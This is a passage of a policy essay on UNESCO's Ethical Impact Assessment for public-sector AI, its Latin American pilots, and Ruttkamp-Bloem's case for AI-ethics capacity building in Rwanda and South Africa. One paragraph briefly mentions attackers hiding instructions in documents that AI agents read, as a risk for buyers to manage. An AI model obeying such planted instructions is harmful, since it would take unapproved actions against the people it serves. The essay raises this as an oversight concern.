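- The supplier hands over the records needed for a 14-day review and pays for re-examining patients if its app was at fault.

The contract should also set the size of the test. With 100 seriously ill patients, an app that actually misses 20 percent of them would still pass by luck about one time in eight. With 400 such patients and a limit of 60 misses, that chance falls below one in a hundred. If a tenth of patients are seriously ill, as in this example, the ministry needs about 4,000 patients for the larger test, which must also be funded.

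A health ministry could also consult the *AI-GUARD Tool*, which the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) developed with the Inter-American Development Bank. The tool helps health bodies judge the strategic value, risks, oversight and bias of an AI project before they introduce it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the retrained app now misses only 10 in 100. Patients might still refuse to use it if it works only in a language they don't speak, if nobody can tell them where their medical data go, or if they have no way to complain. Ruttkamp-Bloem has such problems in mind when she calls trustworthiness a "socio-technical" concept. In her Rathenau Instituut interview, she said that European discussions concentrated on whether the system is robust, safe and accurate. For her, trustworthiness also involves respect for users, which ties it to privacy, inclusion and human oversight.

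Much of the questionnaire covers things that a laboratory test of accuracy would not reveal. To answer it honestly, a team has to find out whether people with disabilities or very little money can use the system, whether people can appeal against a decision, and whether anyone has explained to the public why the government wants the system.

However, Ruttkamp-Bloem draws too sharp a contrast with Europe. To explain why human oversight matters, UNESCO cites the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which link oversight to human autonomy. Trust alone is also a poor guide. By her account, the sellers of the Tanzanian app promised far too much, and anyone who believed them would have trusted the app more than it deserved. The assessment needs to cover both whether the system works for these patients and whether the people in charge of it treat them with respect.

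### Where teams have tried it

The most detailed results come from Latin America, where UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, ran pilots in three countries. *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study from Apolitical, a network for public servants, dates the project to 2024. The city of Bogotá assessed Chatico, its chatbot for citizens. Five public bodies in Peru assessed systems for agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, the company Excelsis tried the method on a chatbot it uses for company data.

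In Bogotá, the exercise raised questions about how the city managed citizens' data and whether anyone supervised the chatbot adequately. The team in Paraguay found gaps between the assessment and national rules. Participants said they had examined aspects of their systems for the first time, and several called the experience transformative. They also asked for plainer language, an interactive online version, modules that let a team concentrate on what matters for its system, and more environmental and social indicators. According to Apolitical, UNESCO is using these suggestions to revise the tool.

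These results are encouraging about the discussions but provide almost no evidence about the systems. Apolitical notes that the published record does not show what the institutions changed afterwards. The chatbots in Bogotá and Paraguay were already in use, so those two pilots tested the assessment as a review of an existing system, although its main purpose is to inform a purchase. Teams typically needed only one or two sessions of about half a day each, which is short enough for busy officials but leaves little time to consult the public unless the team does so separately.

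In February 2024 UNESCO announced that its Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, was committed to designing and carrying out the assessment. Companies' help is valuable because they know things about their products that no official does, but they also sell technology to governments and so have an interest in questions that are easy to answer. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics* (2025) describes an "AI Ethical Impact Assessment 2.0" for the Korean group's own products, though the shared name doesn't show that LG follows UNESCO's method.

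### Weaknesses, and how UNESCO answers them

UNESCO acknowledges that buyers may lack the knowledge to complete the questionnaire. It advises them to answer as much as they can, then put the remaining questions to the supplier and others involved in development. This completes the questionnaire, but the supplier wants the contract, and the official may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. A supplier that has built its product on another company's model may not know the answers either. In the invented example, the supplier's 94 percent figure was true but misleading, and only the ministry's own test revealed the problem. The right to test a product, or to have an independent auditor test it, therefore matters more than a long written answer.

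The ratings are also subjective. UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends on the situation, the perspectives of those concerned and "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". It asks teams to consult widely and to justify each rating at length. The justifications help a reader see why a team chose "serious" over "critical", but two careful teams could still disagree. The likelihood scale is the weakest because its definitions mostly replace one word with another. For example, a "high" likelihood means that the harm is "probable". A ministry could improve this scale by attaching numbers wherever it has test results.

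Teams can also rely less on their own imagination when listing harms. *Testing ethical impact assessment for nano risk governance* tried a different method on four nanotechnology cases. Assessors started by searching the ethics literature for problems that others had already found. Junior staff without ethics training could do this, although some understanding of the issues was advisable. In a case about sharing safety data, the assessors recorded the ethical effects of both sharing and withholding the data. Officials buying AI could likewise record what will happen to patients if they buy nothing.

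UNESCO only encourages governments to publish the assessment, although transparency is one of its two goals. A full answer about security could help an attacker, but a government can withhold those passages and publish the rest. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that she wants residents of Johannesburg, a city full of surveillance cameras, to demand to know what happens to the footage. A published assessment would give them information to start from, and outsiders could spot errors that the buyer had missed. If the assessment isn't published, its quality depends on the honesty of officials who may already have decided to buy. Those officials can also justify a short assessment by calling the project urgent, because the level of detail should be proportionate to a project's scale, expected impacts and urgency.

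Finally, an AI system can change after the purchase. UNESCO calls the assessment a "living document" and wants teams to return to it at regular intervals. It also asks whether the model learns from data in the field. But it does not say how often teams should return to the assessment or which events should prompt a new one, such as a supplier replacing the underlying model. When a company runs a general-purpose model on its own servers, it can replace the model overnight, which can affect every answer in the assessment about accuracy and bias. The invented contract therefore requires notice and a new test.

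AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are even harder to assess with the questionnaire. Its oversight questions concern a decision that a person can check before it takes effect. An agent that reads a patient's file, books an appointment and orders a test makes several decisions in a row, and a person who approves only the last may miss an error in the first. UNESCO warned in 2023 that attackers can hide instructions in documents or websites that a chatbot reads. Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the system can act on them. A buyer should therefore also list which actions the agent may take without approval, and make sure that staff can undo them.

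Someone other than the buyer needs to examine the system once it is running. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) argue that many projects promoted as "AI for good" are never evaluated for their actual effects. They propose an external audit after deployment, in which researchers, public bodies or campaign groups interview the people behind a project, rate the results against a catalogue of criteria and present them in a form the public can debate. Such an audit could have shown whether Bogotá changed anything about Chatico. The auditors would need the city's cooperation because the audit relies on interviews.

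## Her case for capacity building in countries with few resources

Auditing a chatbot or answering one of UNESCO's questionnaires well takes people who know what to ask. When the Rathenau Instituut asked Ruttkamp-Bloem in 2021 which of the Recommendation's policy actions mattered most for Africa, she chose capacity building for AI ethics. She wants this to go beyond courses for officials, so that people across the continent, including those without electricity, understand what AI could do to their lives.

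### From data labelling to the village visit

She argued first that Africans supply labour and data for AI and get little back. Her example was the self-driving car. Companies pay people in West Africa almost nothing to mark what appears in images of city traffic so that a model can learn from them. She compared the conditions to sweatshops and pointed out that the workers will never have access to the technology. Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber also collect data in Africa, and Africans own none of it. They have also had little say over the standards for responsible AI. She saw UNESCO's drafting group as an exception, because earlier guidelines came from the Global North and had at most one African contributor.

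She did not name a labelling company or give wage figures, so that part of her account is hard to check. The wider inequality is well documented. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37 percent of Africans are online, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. By July 2025, only 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy.

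She then argues that people cannot discuss the ethics of AI without knowing what AI is. The Recommendation calls for public awareness programmes, but she told the Rathenau Instituut that in Africa these reach only people in cities, and not the poorest of them. Some people in the countryside have never seen a mobile phone. She concludes that somebody has to go to them in person and explain, with concrete examples, how AI could help or harm them.

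She doubts that software can replace that person. In her 2024 interview with TUM IEAI, she objected to the common claim that generative AI will transform African education for the better. Rural pupils may not have access to the apps, and those who do may have no teacher to help them recognise a bad answer. AI models have become much more reliable since then, which weakens her point about bad answers but not the one about access. Online education and connectivity were still among the topics of her 2025 episode of The RegulatingAI Podcast, *UNESCO’s AI Ethics Framework Ft. Prof. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*.

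In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 32 African countries requested support in building human and institutional capacity for AI, while 26 wanted advice on policy and 21 wanted help with standards. But a government loses nothing by requesting free help, so the survey is weak evidence of how high a priority capacity building is.

### Rwanda's digital ambassadors

Ruttkamp-Bloem uses Rwanda as her model, which launched its Digital Ambassadors Programme in 2017. The government recruits young people with computer skills to teach others in their communities. The original goal was for 5,000 of them to bring five million people online, according to *Growing demand with skill-building*, a case study by A4AI, a coalition for affordable internet access.

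By December 2019 the ambassadors had trained 41,980 people, less than one percent of that goal. The number has grown quickly since then, but the published totals are hard to reconcile. The New Times' *Rwanda receives global recognition for advancing digital inclusion* put the total at more than 3.2 million in July 2025. A press release in the same newspaper, *Rwanda and KOICA re-equip Service Access Points*, gives 4.5 million since 2022 alone. KOICA, South Korea's development agency, funded part of the programme until May 2026, and KT Press' *KOICA and Rwanda Successfully Conclude Project to Boost Digital Literacy* (2026) reports that the KOICA project trained 1,567,034 people.

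| Source | Period | Ambassadors | People trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4AI | 2017 to December 2019 | Goal of 5,000 | 41,980 |
| The New Times, award report | 2017 to July 2025 | Over 2,000 | Over 3.2 million |
| The New Times, press release | Since 2022 | 2,833 | 4,526,486 |
| KT Press | Korean project, 2022 to 2026 | 1,000 | 1,567,034 |

The totals probably cover different parts of the programme, and some may count a person who attended twice as two people.

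It is harder to establish what people gained. A4AI cites an early impact assessment in which 87 percent of trainees reported higher incomes, but it mentions no comparison group. Internet penetration in Rwanda nearly doubled between 2016 and 2020, so incomes might have risen for many trainees even without the training. The partners in the Korean project report that use of online public services rose from 30 to 73 percent, but they were describing their own work.

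Rwanda also reports that digital literacy rose from under 10 percent in 2017 to more than 75 percent in October 2024. According to The New Times' *Rwanda’s digital literacy surges to 75%*, the national statistics institute counts anyone who can apply at least one basic digital skill, such as using any social media, so a person who can post on Facebook but cannot apply for a birth certificate online counts as digitally literate.

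In *Digital literacy evangelists in Rwanda*, Jang (2025) studied the teaching itself, interviewing ambassadors, running surveys and watching training sessions at six rural sites over three weeks. Jang found that the ambassadors had not been trained well and got too little support from institutions. The official measure of literacy also didn't match the programme's aims, which are to get people to use government services and take part in the digital economy. Six sites cannot show how common these problems are nationally, but the study is more informative about quality than another count of trainees.

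Rwanda's experience with digital ambassadors supports Ruttkamp-Bloem's claim that a government can reach rural people by sending somebody to them. But it offers little evidence about teaching AI ethics, which the ambassadors don't teach. *Digital Ambassadors Program* (2025), a project profile from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists their subjects as smart devices, government services, finance, business and online safety.

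A separate programme comes closer to her aim. Rwanda's education ministry is working with MIT RAISE, an AI education initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to train all school teachers in the basics of AI, including how to engage with it critically and ethically. More than 5,000 had taken part by the end of 2025, according to MIT RAISE's *In Rwanda, first round of National Day of AI training*. The training could reach a generation of pupils, though not their parents.

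### South Africa's ambassadors

Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that "we" were trying to introduce a public ambassador programme in South Africa too. NEMISA, a state institute for media and digital skills, runs such a programme, called Ya-Rona, but it is unclear whether this is the one she meant or whether she had any part in it. Ya-Rona began in KwaZulu-Natal in 2020/21. According to the provincial figures in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *NEMISA achievements and challenges; with Deputy Minister* (2024), it had created 276 jobs in five provinces by March 2024. That is far fewer than in Rwanda, which has less than a quarter of South Africa's population.

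NEMISA as a whole taught basic digital literacy to 137,880 people in two years. In its impact study, 91 percent of respondents said the training had made them more interested in exploring the internet and digital devices, and 65 percent used mobile banking, though these figures don't show how many used it before the training. The institute reported that rural areas lacked connections and devices, money for trainers was short, and some young people came hoping for a meal. Online courses were not an easy substitute because only about 20 percent of learners completed them.

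AI is a minor part of this programme too. At the Eastern Cape launch, the communications minister presented digital literacy as a step towards other free courses, including AI (Gungubele, 2023, *Ya-Rona Digital Ambassadors’ Programme launch*). A villager who completes only the basic training may never hear about AI, which Ruttkamp-Bloem wants people to discuss.

The programme has survived so far. In June 2026 NEMISA was recruiting 32 more ambassadors, according to StudentRoom's job advertisement *NEMISA hiring Digital Ambassador (32 x vacancies)* (2026). They were to work from vocational college campuses, which will suit people in remote villages only if the ambassadors travel. Malatsi (2026) told parliament in *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* that the government has been investigating the governance of several agencies, including NEMISA.

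### Epistemic justice and data colonialism

Ruttkamp-Bloem wants ambassadors to bring knowledge to villages, and she also wants the villages' knowledge to reach the people who write the rules. In her Trieste lecture, she made "epistemic justice" a condition for global regulation and explained it as hearing each other and recognising each other's interpretations of the world.

She takes the idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who described two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less than they deserve because of prejudice. For example, a company might dismiss what its African labellers report about their work. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts to make sense of its own experience because others have excluded it from developing them. For example, someone denied a loan by an algorithm cannot formulate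 a complaint if they don't know that algorithms make such decisions.

Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that Africa's exclusion from supposedly global AI debates involves both missing concepts and prejudice among the people who should be listening. She also suspects, but has not tested, a feedback loop in which exclusion lets biased systems through and these systems reinforce the prejudice behind the exclusion. Ambassadors could help with the missing concepts but can do nothing about the prejudice.

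Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that much African ethics starts from the community and duties to others, whereas Western ethics tends to start from the individual and rights. She draws on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, who gave the individual and the community equal moral standing and held that rights come with responsibilities. She doesn't want to weaken human rights, but she expects rules written in the terms of one dominant culture to alienate everyone else and make them less likely to follow the rules.

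Privacy is her usual example. The lecture presents it as a core right in all cultures, but one that a duty-based, collectivist culture may express differently from an individualist one. A village, for instance, might want a say over data about the village even when each resident has consented. She also thinks the value of "living in harmony" in UNESCO's text lost much of its cultural content when states negotiated its final form.

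Data protection offers a rough test of her claim. Microsoft cites UN figures showing that 76 percent of African countries have laws on data protection and privacy, and Okolo and Raji describe the European Union's regulation as the widely accepted model. Parliaments have therefore passed such laws despite their foreign origins. Okolo and Raji cite critics who see a poor fit with local norms, as Ruttkamp-Bloem would expect, but the same critics also mention limited capacity for enforcement. In the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Teki Akuetteh*, an interview with a lawmaking expert from Ghana, the interviewer put the average budget of African data protection authorities at a tenth of Western ones. A regulator that has no inspectors will achieve little even if the law's wording suits local norms. Her explanation may still be right, but nobody can confirm it without separating the effect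 of the laws' wording from that of the regulators' funding.

In her slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem calls for open action against data colonialism without defining it, but her examples fit the usual meaning, in which foreign companies extract data from poorer countries and keep the ownership and most of the benefit. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, compares this to the colonial powers' control of African labour and territory. As an alternative, Ruttkamp-Bloem points to Masakhane, a grassroots group that develops language technology for African languages. Under its principle of data sovereignty, Africans should decide which data represent their communities, keep ultimate ownership, and know how others use the data.

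Microsoft warns that overly strict rules on keeping data within a country hold back innovation and growth in Africa. It has an interest in these rules because it sells cloud services across borders. But it objects mainly to rules about where data are stored, and a community could own data on a foreign server under a contract that a court would enforce.

### Expert networks and the money behind them

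In Trieste, Ruttkamp-Bloem presented UNESCO's plans for a roster of specialists, called AI Experts Without Borders, and a women's network, called Women4EthicalAI. Both now exist. A roster is much cheaper than training specialists in every country, but a country loses a visiting expert's knowledge when the expert leaves, unless local people have worked alongside them.

The UN advisory body on which she served made more ambitious proposals in its final report, in September 2024: a network of centres that would share expertise, computing power and training data, and a global fund to help countries that cannot afford these things. When the General Assembly set up the scientific panel, it also created a regular dialogue between governments, but not the fund. Governments agreed first on advice and discussion, which cost much less than computing power.

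UNESCO is about to lose money too. In July 2025 the United States, which contributed about 8 percent of UNESCO's budget, announced that it would leave the agency at the end of December 2026. The readiness assessments may be partly protected, because other donors have paid for some of them, as Japan did in Namibia and an American foundation did in India. It could be harder to pay for the headquarters staff who support the national teams.

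The ambassadors also depend on outside money. Rwanda's programme has had support from the World Bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and KOICA, South Korea's aid agency. The Korean project has ended, but the ICT ministry says it will continue to expand the programme. The ministry's ability to keep paying and training the ambassadors will be a better test of lasting capacity than the number of people they have taught.

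### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Lameck Amugongo, the critic of Namibia's assessment, would rather pay for electricity and computer labs. Others put computing power first. At a 2025 session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, recorded in *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said that Brazil has 1 percent of the world's data centres and 0.2 percent of its computing power. He argued for an international alliance that would let countries use computing power without having to own it.

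Ruttkamp-Bloem concedes part of this. She told the Rathenau Instituut that people without electricity often don't care about AI because they have different needs, but she argued that AI will affect them anyway and may marginalize them further. That is a reason not to ignore them, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, and she offered no ranking.

The Korean project cost $4.5 million, or just under $3 for each person trained, not counting what Rwanda spent. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a single leading AI model will cost $1 billion by 2027, so cancelling the ambassadors would buy very little computing power on that scale. Electricity is a more serious alternative. If connecting a home costs $500 (an assumed figure), the same money would give 9,000 homes electric light every evening. For the training to be as good a use of the money, a few hours of instruction for about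 170 people would have to be worth as much as connecting one home.

The choice also depends on the place. A4AI found that the price of data and devices limited what Rwandans could do with their training, and NEMISA had similar trouble. Lessons in using online services are of little use where there is no signal or power, but make more sense where the network exists and people don't use it, as in much of Namibia. People can discuss AI in clinics or surveillance cameras without a device, so Ruttkamp-Bloem's case for visiting unconnected villages is stronger for AI ethics than for the digital skills that ambassadors have mostly taught.

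### Who sets the agenda, and who owns the result?

Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate the rules for AI and sideline the priorities of other countries. Capacity building can have the same fault. NEMISA's partners include Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cisco. They may provide excellent courses, but a company has little reason to teach people to ask awkward questions about its products. Rwanda's ambassadors largely train people to use platforms the state wants them to use, which may make people's lives easier but is different from teaching them to question the state.

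Ruttkamp-Bloem shares the concern. She wants capacity building, but "not in the empty sense of the word", and wants outsiders to respect local cultures when they help. She has not set out a procedure for when a donor and a community disagree. Alternatively, African institutions could set more of the agenda themselves. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which drew on dozens of experts from the continent, prioritizes African values such as Ubuntu and lists harm to those values among the main risks. Like the Recommendation, the strategy is not binding.

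A public may be well informed about AI and still own none of the technology. In September 2026 Mmapaseka Steve Letsike, a South African deputy minister, said that internet access was no longer enough. She distinguished connection and capability from "command", meaning the ability to shape the technologies themselves (SAnews, *Call for inclusive approach to AI revolution*, 2026). A readiness assessment can record that a country imports its AI services, but it will not end those imports.

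Ruttkamp-Bloem proposes political pressure, through data activism and citizens who demand answers. Governments could add to this pressure when they buy AI. A health ministry can refuse a contract that gives the supplier ownership of patients' data, and several small countries that negotiate together can refuse more credibly than one. This would not help the people in West Africa who label traffic scenes for car companies, because no African ministry is buying the cars. They need enforceable labour law where they work, or rules in the car companies' home countries that cover the whole supply chain.
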